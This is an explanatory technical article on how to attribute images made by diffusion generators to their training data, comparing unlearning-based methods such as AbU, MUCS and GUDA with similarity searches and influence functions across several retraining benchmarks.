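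The loss measure also resembles what AbU optimises. AbU raises the denoising loss on the query and ranks photographs by how much their own denoising loss rises, and the test then measures the denoising loss on the query. The test isn't circular, because the retrained model starts from random weights, not from the unlearned model. If AbU had chosen irrelevant photographs, the query's loss would have risen no more than after random removal. Still, AbU has an advantage when methods are compared on the quantity it is built around. The two comparisons of regenerated pictures are more independent evidence. On those, AbU is at best level with D-TRAK, while AbU+ is ahead by CLIP similarity and slightly behind by pixel error.

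DINO's results weaken the case against using resemblance to find influential images. DINO uses no information about the generator, yet it beat TRAK on all three measures at $K=4{,}000$. Other kinds of resemblance did much worse. At $K=500$, choosing photographs by their pixels raised the loss by 3.59 and choosing them by their captions raised it by 3.82, both close to chance. DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, reached 3.89. Without retraining, no one could have known that the older network was the better choice.

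### Five hundred chosen photographs against random ones

A loss rise of $5.57\times10^{-3}$ is hard to interpret by itself, so Wang and colleagues looked for the number of random photographs whose removal raises the loss by the same amount. They trained a series of models with random photographs removed, from 500 up to nearly the whole training set, and compared the losses. Removing the 500 photographs that AbU chose raised the loss as much as removing 57,500 random ones, or 48.6% of the training set. The equivalent number was 55,800 for D-TRAK's choices and 44,300 for DINO's.

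So removing one photograph chosen by AbU had about as much effect as removing 115 random ones, which is strong evidence that the choice is far from arbitrary. But the comparison also suggests that the query's sources extend well beyond those 500. A random 48.6% of the training set includes, on average, 243 of the 500 chosen photographs. If only the 500 mattered and their effects added up, losing 243 of them would have raised the loss about half as much as losing all of them. The rest of the increase must have another cause, most obviously the removal of the 57,000 or so other photographs.

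Shorter training may also have contributed. The recipe fixes the number of passes through the data at 200, so a model that trains on half the photographs also gets about half as many weight updates. The equivalent numbers can also exaggerate small differences in loss, because the loss barely responds to random removal at first and rises slowly after that. For example, the statistically insignificant gap of 0.13 between AbU and D-TRAK becomes a difference of 1,700 photographs.

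### Whether other pictures survive

A method could do well in the leave-K-out test by finding photographs that the generator needs for everything. Removing those would damage the query along with every other picture. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues took 40 of the models retrained without AbU's choices and generated two more groups of pictures with each. The related pictures used the 100 validation captions most similar to the query's prompt, and the unrelated ones used 99 other captions. The table gives the CLIP similarity between each model's pictures and the original model's:

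| Photographs removed | Query image | Related pictures | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The unrelated pictures stayed at 0.79 throughout, the same value that the 110 queries have after random removal, so they changed about as much as pictures do after any retraining. The related pictures stayed closer to their originals than the unrelated ones did. This is surprising, and there is no random-removal figure for the related pictures that might explain it. The pixel error of the related pictures rose from 0.039 to 0.046 as the number of removed photographs grew from 500 to 4,000, while that of the unrelated pictures remained at 0.041. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing a larger set of influential photographs starts to affect related concepts as well. One would expect this if a freeway scene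 with one bus shares many of its sources with other freeway scenes.

### Pictures with known sources

Retraining is only practical for small generators. For large ones, the 2023 benchmark of customised models by Wang and colleagues adds influence instead of removing it, by fine-tuning an already trained generator on one or a few exemplar images. An exemplar showing a cat, for example, is captioned with an invented word, as in "V\* cat". Prompts containing V\* then produce new pictures of that cat in other settings, or as a tattoo or a watercolour.

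Fine-tuning each model takes about six minutes, so the benchmark could be large, with more than 18,000 customised models and over four million generated pictures. Each object model was trained on a single photograph. The style models were each trained on either about seven images by users of an online portfolio site or about twelve paintings by a well-known artist such as Cézanne.

For the AbU test, Wang and colleagues used 20 of these models, ten for objects and ten for styles, and generated 20 pictures with each, making 400 queries. For each query, AbU had to find the exemplars in a pool that also held 100,000 images from LAION, the web collection used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues mainly compared AbU with DINO and CLIP features they had tuned on this benchmark.

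AbU did about as well as the tuned features on objects and much better on artist styles. D-TRAK came second on styles but did worse on objects. AbU's advantage on styles makes sense because a picture of flowers in a painter's style resembles both photographs of flowers and the painter's other work. Image matching has to weight one resemblance over the other, and sometimes it favors the flowers. AbU works with the generator itself, on which the paintings had a distinct effect and the flower photographs did not.

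Only the exemplars' captions contain the invented word, so the word alone could have identified the exemplars. Wang and colleagues repeated the test without the word in the prompts, and AbU's results were worse but still good.

Success on this benchmark may not carry over to ordinary training. The exemplars are few, and the generator was trained on them last and many times over, so their influence is unusually concentrated. The original training images also affect the pictures, but the benchmark counts them all as wrong answers. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues checked how far their results extend by fine-tuning generators on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated COCO photographs instead of a single concept. They tested whether the image features that did best on the benchmark were also best at finding those photographs. The correlation between performance on the two tasks was 0.85, 0.89 and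 0.79 for the first three sizes, but only 0.10 for 1,000 photographs. The COCO generator was trained on 118,287 photographs, far more than the largest of these sets.

In the leave-K-out test, tuning on the benchmark made almost no difference for DINO. With 4,000 photographs removed, the loss rose by 8.11 with tuned features and by 8.06 with untuned ones. Tuning raised the increase for CLIP from 6.44 to 6.94, still far below AbU's. So a method can learn to find exemplars without getting much better at finding the sources of an ordinary generated image. AbU did well in both tests, though with different settings.

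### The linear datamodeling score

Papers on influence functions mostly report the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead, which tests whether sums of a method's scores predict the outputs of models trained on random parts of the data. For $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and a model output $f$, such as the denoising loss on the query, it is the rank correlation

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(\hat z,z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

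Park and colleagues proposed the score because they found the alternatives unsatisfactory. Judging the top-ranked images by eye is subjective, measuring exact leave-one-out effects requires too many retrainings, and results on practical tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples, depend too much on the details of the task.

The score also takes much less compute than the leave-K-out test. The subsets don't depend on the query or the method, so the same models can be used for every query and method.

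*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, used the same 64 models for 500 generated images. Each model was trained on half the data, which would take about eight hours on the COCO generator, or about 500 hours for all 64. That is a tenth of the time the leave-K-out test takes for a single method. Zheng and colleagues train three models per subset to average out the randomness of training, which triples the time but still takes less than the leave-K-out test.

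Influence functions suit this test because their scores are meant to be added together. The test remains common in work on diffusion models. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) calls it the most widely used benchmark for attribution.

Wang and colleagues reject the LDS because the scores from AbU and image matching are not additive. To see how a sum of scores can favour the wrong method, suppose a training set has four photographs. Photographs $a$ and $b$ are near-duplicates showing the same bus. Including either one improves the model's representation of the query by 6 points, and including both adds nothing more. Photograph $c$ adds 2 points and $d$ adds 1. Method X gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ the scores 3, 3, 2 and 1, while method Y gives them 2, 2, 3 and 1.

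| Model trained on | Actual quality | Prediction of X | Prediction of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| $a,c$ | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| $a,d$ | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $b,c$ | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| $b,d$ | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $c,d$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Retraining without X's top two photographs, $a$ and $b$, lowers the quality from 9 to 3, while retraining without Y's top two, $c$ and one of the buses, lowers it only to 7. Y still has the better LDS, at 0.49 compared with 0.39 for X.

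*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that such interactions occur even in linear regression. If a training set contains $m$ identical copies of an example, removing all of them has

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

times the effect of removing one, where $h$ measures how strongly the model's fit to that example depends on the example itself. With two copies and $h=0.4$, the effect of removing both is six times that of removing one, whereas adding the individual effects would give only twice. The paper therefore asks whether a high LDS means better attribution or just a better match with the assumption that effects add up. Serrà and colleagues cite this criticism and consider leave-K-out retraining the only reliable test for diffusion models. *Concept-TRAK* raises a related problem with features that appear in more than half of the training images, such as eyeglasses in a collection of portraits.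 Removing some of those images may change little until enough of them are gone, and then the effect rises sharply.

The LDS is still useful despite these objections. Both it and the leave-K-out test rank D-TRAK above TRAK, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* still considers it appropriate for questions about a single number for a whole image. The LDS also takes into account the scores of images outside the top $K$, which the leave-K-out test ignores. A method could find the right 500 photographs and give the other 117,787 random scores without doing any worse in a leave-K-out test with $K=500$. That would be good enough for someone who wants to see the main sources of a picture, but not for a platform that has to divide a payment among all its contributors.

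## Why did later tests find the original method near chance, and what did a redesign change?

In the 2024 retraining test, AbU matched or slightly outperformed D-TRAK. In May 2026, Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI retrained generators on three datasets and found that AbU's choices were hardly better than random ones. They also introduced MUCS (mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew), which still makes the model forget the query but changes both the forgetting step and the score. MUCS had the highest average result on all three datasets.

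### A retraining test with pooled removals

The test used CIFAR-10 without prompts, ArtBench10 (artworks in ten styles) with the style as the prompt, and COCO with its captions as prompts. The images were small, at 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 for the other two. The generators were diffusion transformers with 100 to 146 million weights, which use the same kind of layers as language models. They followed the EDM design, in which the generator predicts clean images.

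Training one of these models takes one to two days on an H100 processor, so Serrà and colleagues pooled the removals instead of retraining separately for every query. They generated 20 pictures, used each method to list the top 2% of training images for every picture, and removed all 20 of that method's lists at once, up to 40% of the data. They then trained a new model from scratch on the rest and generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise. They did this six times with different starting weights and seeds, which gave 120 pictures per method and took six retrainings per method and dataset, compared with 330 per method in 2024.

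They compared each new picture with its original on four measures of similarity:

- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches;
- SSCD, whose features come from a network trained to detect copies;
- LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of how different two pictures look;
- CLIP, which compares content.

The result for each measure is an AUC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the probability that a picture regenerated after a method's removals is less like its original than one regenerated after random removals. An AUC of 0.5 means the method's removals had no more effect than random ones, and 1 means every picture changed more than any picture did after random removals. With 120 pictures in each group, an AUC would exceed about 0.56 by chance one time in twenty if the pictures were independent.

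The table shows the average of the four measures. "Prompt similarity" picks the training images whose style or caption is closest to the query's. CIFAR-10 has no prompts, so it uses the image class instead.

| Training images chosen by | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt similarity | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DINOv2 image similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
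| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Forward-INF | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

Only one of AbU's twelve AUCs is above 0.56, the one for the CLIP measure on CIFAR-10. MUCS significantly beat its closest competitor on all four measures for CIFAR-10, three for ArtBench10, and only one, LPIPS, for COCO.

On COCO, MUCS also did worse on the CLIP measure (0.715) than choosing photographs by CLIP similarity (0.764) or DINOv2 similarity (0.766). CLIP similarity has an advantage when the measure also uses CLIP, but DINOv2 uses different features and did just as well. Both similarity searches probably remove photographs with the same content as the query, so the regenerated picture shows something else. MUCS did better on the other three measures, which respond more to layout and detail.

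A rough comparison with the 2024 test is possible, since both tests measured the CLIP similarity of regenerated COCO pictures. Wang and colleagues published averages and standard errors, which convert to an approximate AUC if the similarities follow a normal distribution:

| Photographs chosen by | 2024, 0.85% removed | 2024, 3.4% removed | 2026, 2% removed per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbU | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
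| D-TRAK | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DINOv2 image similarity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

D-TRAK did somewhat worse in 2026 than expected from the earlier figures, and the two similarity searches did about as well as expected or better. But AbU fell from D-TRAK's level to chance. Whatever caused the drop must have affected AbU far more than the other methods.

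### The same images for every query

AbU chose many of the same training images regardless of the query. On CIFAR-10, the top 2% is a list of 1,000 images. Two random lists would share about 20 images, but AbU's lists for two different queries shared 320 on average, or 32%. The overlap was 40% on ArtBench10 and 26% on COCO. For the other methods it was between 2% and 7%, except for Forward-INF on CIFAR-10, at 11%. MUCS had an overlap of 3% to 4%.

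So AbU's ranking depended heavily on the training images and much less on the query. One possible cause is that the forgetting step makes the model worse at everything, in which case the images with the most sensitive losses would rank highest for every query.

Measurement noise could also make the top-ranked images for different queries overlap. AbU can reuse one measurement of an image's original loss for every query. If that measurement is too low, the image's score is too high every time. If the scores were pure noise, with errors of equal size in the losses before and after unlearning, the top 2% for two queries would still share about 17% of their images. Images whose loss varies a lot between noise draws would also reach the top more often, which would increase the overlap.

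The original implementation doesn't seem to have behaved like this. In the examples Wang and colleagues published, AbU retrieved images of buses for a picture of a bus and images of skiers for a picture of skiers. Examples are weak evidence, though, and the 2024 paper doesn't report the overlap.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Nobody has run both versions of AbU on the same generator, so any explanation is partly inference. Differences between the tests include the code, settings, network, noise and the way images were removed.

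The simplest explanation for the result would be a mistake in Serrà and colleagues' own version of AbU. They took some care to avoid one, and they thank Woosung Choi for reviewing the code. Choi had already worked on *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025), which adapted AbU to a diffusion transformer trained on 115,000 music tracks. Serrà and colleagues have also released their code, for illustration and without support, so others can check it.

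The settings are a more plausible explanation. D-TRAK and DAS were tuned on each dataset, while AbU and Forward-INF were tuned only on CIFAR-10. AbU's step size doesn't transfer easily. On the 2024 COCO generator, Wang and colleagues used 0.01 when changing the cross-attention key and value matrices, and 0.0005 when changing all the weights. On customised models they used 0.1 for a hundred steps, but 10 for a single step. A value chosen for CIFAR-10 could therefore be far off for the other two datasets. But AbU reached only 0.548 on CIFAR-10, so poor transfer between datasets can't fully explain the result.

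Forward-INF's results also suggest a problem with AbU's forgetting step. In 2024, AbU did no better than chance without its Fisher penalty. Forward-INF has no such penalty, yet in 2026 it clearly beat AbU on ArtBench10 and COCO and roughly matched it on CIFAR-10. The Fisher-weighted step therefore appears not to have helped on these generators.

The networks also differ. AbU normally changes only the key and value matrices that process the text prompt, but the CIFAR-10 generator takes no prompt. In the other two, a small two-layer network processes the condition, and the paper describes no cross-attention to text. AbU presumably had to change other weights, but the paper doesn't specify which.

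Wang and colleagues tested the choice of weights. With 4,000 photographs removed, the query's loss rose by $8.4\times10^{-3}$ when AbU had changed all the weights, compared with $9.8\times10^{-3}$ when it had changed only the key and value matrices and $3.5\times10^{-3}$ for random removal. Changing all the weights therefore made AbU worse on that generator, but still much better than random removal. Serrà and colleagues also tried a U-Net, the older type of network used in 2024, and report equivalent results, but they give no figures and don't say whether those trials included AbU.

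Noise has been tested only indirectly. When Serrà and colleagues measured MUCS's two losses using different noise for each, its average AUC on COCO fell from 0.757 to 0.61. But the original AbU also used different noise for its two losses and still did well. Noise could therefore explain the conflict only together with something else, such as a forgetting step so small that the noise hides its effect.

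Pooled removal is an unlikely cause. It slightly disadvantages AbU, because overlapping lists remove fewer images in total. The reported overlaps imply that AbU's 20 lists covered at most 28% of CIFAR-10, 25% of ArtBench10 and 30% of COCO, whereas 20 random lists cover about 33%. But the test still removed all of each query's own top 2%, and the other methods did well under the same conditions.

The most plausible explanation is that the forgetting step suited these generators badly, so the ranking mostly reflected general damage to the model or noise. Serrà and colleagues similarly suggest that the method's formulation and the difficulty of choosing its settings were to blame. Running AbU with shared noise and separate tuning for each dataset would test this directly, but the published ablations change only MUCS.

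Apparently, no one has published a reply to the 2026 result or independently replicated either test. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested AbU+ on the same generator and queries as in 2024. *GUDA* also reports poor results for AbU, on artistic styles, but it too comes from Sony AI. So far, AbU works well on one generator with settings chosen for that generator, and users of other generators have no good reason to expect the same.

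### How MUCS makes the model forget

MUCS replaces AbU's Fisher penalty with actual training. It copies the generator and trains the copy on two things at once, lowering the loss on ordinary training images and raising it on the query. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MUCS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\epsilon}\big[\min\big(\ell(\hat z,\sigma,\epsilon,\theta),\,L_{\text{null}}\big)\big]$$

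Here $\ell$ is the loss for one noise level $\sigma$ and one noise map $\epsilon$. The first term is the usual training loss, averaged over random training images $z$. Each step uses 100 training images and 100 copies of the query, each with its own noise. The first term uses training images directly to preserve what the model has learned, so there is no need to approximate the training loss with a quadratic function or estimate its curvature.

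MUCS sets the weight $\lambda$ to 0.2. In AbU's objective, the query counts as one example against the whole training set, which would correspond to a $\lambda$ of $1/N$, or 0.00002 for 50,000 images. MUCS gives the query about 10,000 times as much weight, so it needs another way to limit the forgetting.

The limit is $L_{\text{null}}$, the average loss of an untrained network with random weights. MUCS estimates it once, from a few thousand noisy images. For a well-calibrated EDM model, it is 1. Once the query's loss for a noise draw exceeds this limit, the minimum in the formula becomes constant, and that draw no longer affects the weights.

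Forgetting stops when the average of the capped losses reaches 95% of the ceiling. Suppose four noise draws give losses of 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, with a ceiling of 1. By the plain average of 1.08, the model would seem to have forgotten the query, although it still denoises the query well for the first draw. With the last two losses capped at 1, the average is 0.78, below the required 0.95, so training continues, and only the first two draws influence the next step. Queries that are harder to forget get more steps, with an average of 109 on COCO.

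MUCS otherwise keeps the generator's original training setup, including the optimiser and the distribution of noise levels, but it uses a learning rate ten times lower and updates only the fully connected layers.

Raising the query's loss nearly to that of an untrained network is much more drastic than removing an image from the training data. A generator that has never seen a particular bus picture can still denoise it well, and even removing thousands of chosen photographs raised the query's loss only slightly in the 2024 test. The argument that forgetting works equally in both directions holds only for very small changes, so it doesn't explain why MUCS succeeds. The evidence for the method comes from its retraining results, and Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that its theoretical guarantees are limited.

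### How MUCS scores a training image

MUCS measures the loss of each training image before and after forgetting, using 100 fixed pairs of noise level and noise map. If $\ell_1$ is the original model's loss for pair $j$ and $\ell_2$ is the altered model's, the score is

$$a(z)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{\ell_2(z,\sigma_j,\epsilon_j)-\ell_1(z,\sigma_j,\epsilon_j)}{\ell_2(z,\sigma_j,\epsilon_j)+\ell_1(z,\sigma_j,\epsilon_j)+0.001}$$

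The small constant prevents division by zero. Dividing by the sum of the two losses turns the difference into a relative change between −1 and 1, which the paper calls a normalised skew. If a loss doubles, its score is about 0.33 whether it began at 0.1 or 0.5.

The following invented example uses two photographs and only two noise pairs:

| Photograph | Pair 1, before → after | Pair 2, before → after | Average difference | MUCS score |
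|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Single bus | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.16 |

For the single bus, the first pair gives $0.04/(0.14+0.10+0.001)=0.166$ and the second gives $0.03/(0.11+0.08+0.001)=0.157$, which average about 0.16. Subtraction alone would rank the busy street first because its initial losses are larger. MUCS ranks the single bus first because its loss rose by about 40%, compared with 10% for the street.

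The example also shows why the noise has to be the same for both models. If the original model were measured with pair 1 and the altered model with pair 2, the street's loss would appear to fall from 0.50 to 0.44, even though the altered model is worse on both pairs. In general, if both losses vary between noise draws with a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their difference is

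$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With separate noise, $\rho$ is 0 and the result is $1.41s$. With shared noise, a slightly altered model makes nearly the same errors as the original. If $\rho$ were 0.99, the result would be $0.14s$, and matching that with separate noise would take a hundred times as many draws. MUCS also uses the same 100 pairs for every training image, so no image gets an easier set than another.

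The noise levels come from the first 70% of the steps the generator follows to make a picture. The remaining steps, where the noise is weakest, mostly add small details and texture. With the published settings, the levels used run from $\sigma=80$ down to about 0.31, for pixel values between −1 and 1, and half of them are above 8.5. During training, fewer than 0.3% of draws are above 8.5, and about half are below 0.31. The score therefore depends mainly on heavily noised images, in which only coarse features such as layout and colour are still visible.

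### Which changes mattered

Serrà and colleagues changed one part of MUCS at a time and repeated the retraining test on COCO:

| Change to MUCS | Average AUC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.757 | – |
| Weight on forgetting of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 0.733 | −3.2% |
| Weight on forgetting of 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.735 | −2.9% |
| Slightly different noise levels while forgetting | 0.738 | −2.5% |
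| No ceiling, and 109 steps for every query | 0.725 | −4.2% |
| Forgetting in the whole transformer block | 0.732 | −3.3% |
| Plain subtraction in the score | 0.714 | −5.7% |
| Different noise for the two models | 0.614 | −19.0% |
| Scoring on the whole generation schedule | 0.746 | −1.6% |
| Scoring on the training noise levels | 0.718 | −5.3% |

Sharing the noise matters by far the most. Without it, the score dropped by 19%. Because random choices already score 0.5, that drop erased more than half of MUCS's advantage over chance and left it about level with Forward-INF on the same dataset.

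The other effects are uncertain. An AUC based on 120 pictures has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and most of the changes lowered the average by about that much. All nine variants did worse than the full method, but this is weak evidence that each part helps, because they are all compared with the same result. If that result was slightly high by chance, every variant would look worse. The 5.7% loss from plain subtraction is suggestive at most.

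Shared noise and relative scores don't depend on how the model forgets, so AbU could use both without changing its Fisher-weighted step. Serrà and colleagues hope that other methods will use them.

### Combining methods

Different methods can succeed with quite different lists of images. On ArtBench10, the top 2% chosen by MUCS shared only 36% of its images with D-TRAK's and 33% with DAS's, although all three methods clearly beat random removal. The lists from D-TRAK and DAS, which are closely related, shared 61%. Removing any of several sets of training images may change a given picture, so there may not be one correct set that every good method should find.

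A combination of methods might do better than any single one, so Serrà and colleagues converted each method's scores to ranks and added the ranks, giving more weight to the methods that had done better. The weights were 10 for MUCS, 7 for DAS, 6 for D-TRAK, 5 each for DINOv2 and CLIP, 3 for prompt similarity, 2 for Forward-INF and 0 for AbU.

| Methods combined | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
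| MUCS alone | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| All except AbU | 0.834 | 0.859 | 0.801 |
| MUCS and the three similarity searches | 0.713 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| All except AbU and MUCS | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| The three similarity searches | 0.605 | 0.709 | 0.755 |

Combining MUCS with the similarity searches improved results on COCO, made little difference on ArtBench10, and worsened results on CIFAR-10, where MUCS was already strong and the similarity searches were weak. The weights were based on results from the same test, so they may suit new datasets less well. A user would also have to retrain to find out whether a combination helps on a new dataset.

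On COCO, the three similarity searches together reached 0.755, almost the same as MUCS, without using the generator. By the CLIP measure they reached 0.806, the highest of any method or combination on that dataset. Adding MUCS to them raised the average to 0.801, so MUCS found influential photographs that they missed. On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench10, the same three searches were far behind MUCS, so how well resemblance predicts influence depends heavily on the dataset.

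## Can influence be assigned to an artist, style or class instead of single images?

An artist who asks whether a generated picture depended on their work usually means their whole portfolio, not one painting. Adding up the scores of the artist's individual images can give a badly wrong estimate of the portfolio's influence when some of those images can replace each other.

Suppose artist A has two nearly identical harbour paintings in the training set, and artist B has two quite different garden paintings. The table shows, in invented units, how much worse a retrained model represents a generated harbour scene:

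| Paintings removed | Artist A | Artist B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.2 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both at once | 6 | 2 |

The sum ranks B above A, although removing all of A's work does three times as much damage as removing all of B's. Measuring what each painting adds has the opposite problem: it overstates A's influence. For a model that has seen neither of A's paintings, adding either one alone brings a gain of 5.8. These gains sum to 11.6, but adding both paintings brings a gain of only 6.

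*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* traces the problem to the linear influence formula, which uses only the slope of the query's loss. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_0)$, so that removing image $i$ moves the weights by about $u_i/N$. The paper's estimate for a set $S$ adds a curvature term:

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)^\top\sum_{i\in S}u_i\;+\;\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top B_{\hat z}\,u_j$$

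$B_{\hat z}$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. For two identical images, the first term is twice as large as for one, but the second is four times as large. This estimate tracked the results of group retraining better than the plain sum did on six combinations of dataset and model, none of which included a diffusion model. The effects of training examples can also offset each other. *Most Influential Subset Selection* constructs regressions in which removing two points shifts a prediction less than removing just one of them, even though removing either point alone shifts it in the same direction.

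Summed influence scores can still rank groups well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Summed influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, often by a wide margin, but its rank correlation with the effect measured by retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. They also found counterexamples, so the good ranking depends on properties of real datasets that nobody has fully identified. Logistic regression is a much easier case than a diffusion model.

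### Unlearning each group once

*GUDA* (group unlearning-based data attribution), which Murata and colleagues released in January 2026 and revised in June, measures a group's influence directly instead of adding up the influence of its individual images. For each group, such as all the horse images, it starts from the original trained generator and unlearns that whole group. It then compares how well a given query image fits the original model and each altered model.

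GUDA works in the direct order, from training data to output, so it doesn't rely on the hypothesis behind mirrored unlearning. But the altered model must resemble one trained without the group. The paper calls such training leave-one-group-out retraining and uses it as the reference.

The direct order is practical for groups because GUDA needs only one altered model per group. Unlearning 16 painting styles took a little over seven hours, or about 27 minutes per style. At that rate, unlearning a million images one at a time would take 52 years. Every query also has to go through all the altered models, which is quick for 16 models but impractical for a million.

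### The ELBO as a score

GUDA would ideally measure how much the log-probability of the query falls when the group is missing. That takes too much computation to repeat for every model and query, so it uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that can never exceed the log-probability. For a diffusion model, the bound comes from comparing denoising steps:

$$\text{ELBO}(\hat x\,|\,c;\theta)=\text{constant}-\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,\hat x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\right]$$

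Here $q$ describes the ideal step from a noisy picture to a slightly cleaner one, given the finished picture $\hat x$. The model's own step, $p_\theta$, has to do without that knowledge. KL measures how far apart the two are. The usual denoising loss is a reweighted form of the same sum. With $\theta_{-k}$ for the weights after unlearning group $k$, the score is

$$\text{GUDA}_k=\text{ELBO}(\hat x\,|\,c;\theta_0)-\text{ELBO}(\hat x\,|\,c;\theta_{-k})$$

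A positive score means that the original model fits the picture better. GUDA evaluates every tenth timestep. It also gives all the models the same noise, which proved important for MUCS too.

The gap between the bound and the true log-probability can differ between two models, which would distort the score. Murata and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by estimating the log-probabilities with a much slower method. Changes in the bound and in the estimated log-probability had a correlation of 0.82, but the most influential class was the same under both measures for only 68% of the pictures. Errors in the slower estimate may explain part of the disagreement.

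### Redirecting a class towards its neighbours

GUDA's training objective has one term for forgetting the group and another for preserving the rest. The preservation term penalises any change in the model's noise predictions on the retained images, whereas AbU penalises changes to the weights. The forgetting term depends on whether the generator takes a prompt.

For generators without prompts, GUDA adapts a method for deleting training data that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed in *ReTrack*. They observed that a model forgets slowly if it only continues training on the retained images. Noisy images of cars and deer rarely look like noisy horses, so a model that has to forget horses gets little training on the inputs where its behaviour has to change. Gradient ascent on the horse images is faster but causes catastrophic forgetting.

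ReTrack instead adds noise to a horse and trains the model to denoise it towards similar images that remain in the dataset. For the noisy picture $x_t$, the target noise is

$$\bar\epsilon_t(x_t)=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(r)}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad w_r\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(r)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Each fraction is the noise that would have turned the retained image $x^{(r)}$ into $x_t$, and the weight $w_r$ reflects how plausible that noise is. The weights add up to one and fall off quickly with distance. Suppose $1-\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and the squared distance in the exponent is 10 for a deer and 11 for a dog. The deer then gets 73% of the weight and the dog 27%. If the dog's squared distance is 14 instead, it gets only 2%. GUDA therefore uses only the ten nearest retained images, and using one or fifty made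 almost no difference to its results.

This objective would be equivalent to training on the retained images alone if it included a correction for how often such noisy pictures would arise from those images. GUDA leaves out the correction, stops after 20 passes through the data and adds the preservation term, which keeps the model close to the original. *GUDA* gives no bound on the resulting error, so the support for the method is its agreement with retraining.

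### Swapping the style words

Redirection is not enough on its own in a text-to-image model, because removing a style such as abstract painting from the training data also removes the prompts that describe it. ReTrack's target is an average over retained images, but none of them has the forgotten style's prompt, so there is nothing to average.

GUDA solves this by keeping the subject of the prompt and replacing its style words with those of a retained style. In one of the paper's examples, words for abstract painting such as "dynamic forms" and "energetic" give way to "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". Let $c_f$ be the original prompt and $c_a$ the new one. The altered model learns to respond to the old prompt as the original model responds to the new one:

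$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c_a,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The replacement style is random, but styles whose descriptions are closer to the forgotten one in CLIP's feature space are more likely. This preference has little effect on finding the top style. Choosing replacement styles uniformly lowered agreement with the reference from 45.6% to 44.7%, or three pictures out of 320. It had a larger effect on the ranking of all the styles, reducing the rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.10. Deleting the style words without replacing them lowered the agreement to 40.0%.

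### Ten classes of small photographs

For CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues trained a full model and ten reference models from scratch, each leaving out a different class. They generated 2,048 pictures with the full model and ranked the ten classes by influence on each picture. "Top class" in the table is how often a method's ranking and the reference ranking had the same class first, and "top three" is the average overlap between their three highest classes.

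| Method | Top class | Top three | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 47.5% | 0.265 |
| DAS, averaged over each class | 71.6% | 47.3% | 0.267 |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 46.2% | 0.246 |
| GUDA with ESD unlearning | 61.9% | 45.7% | 0.241 |
| D-TRAK, summed over each class | 60.9% | 46.6% | 0.258 |
| TRAK, summed over each class | 11.8% | 31.3% | 0.030 |
| Random order | 10% | 30% | 0 |

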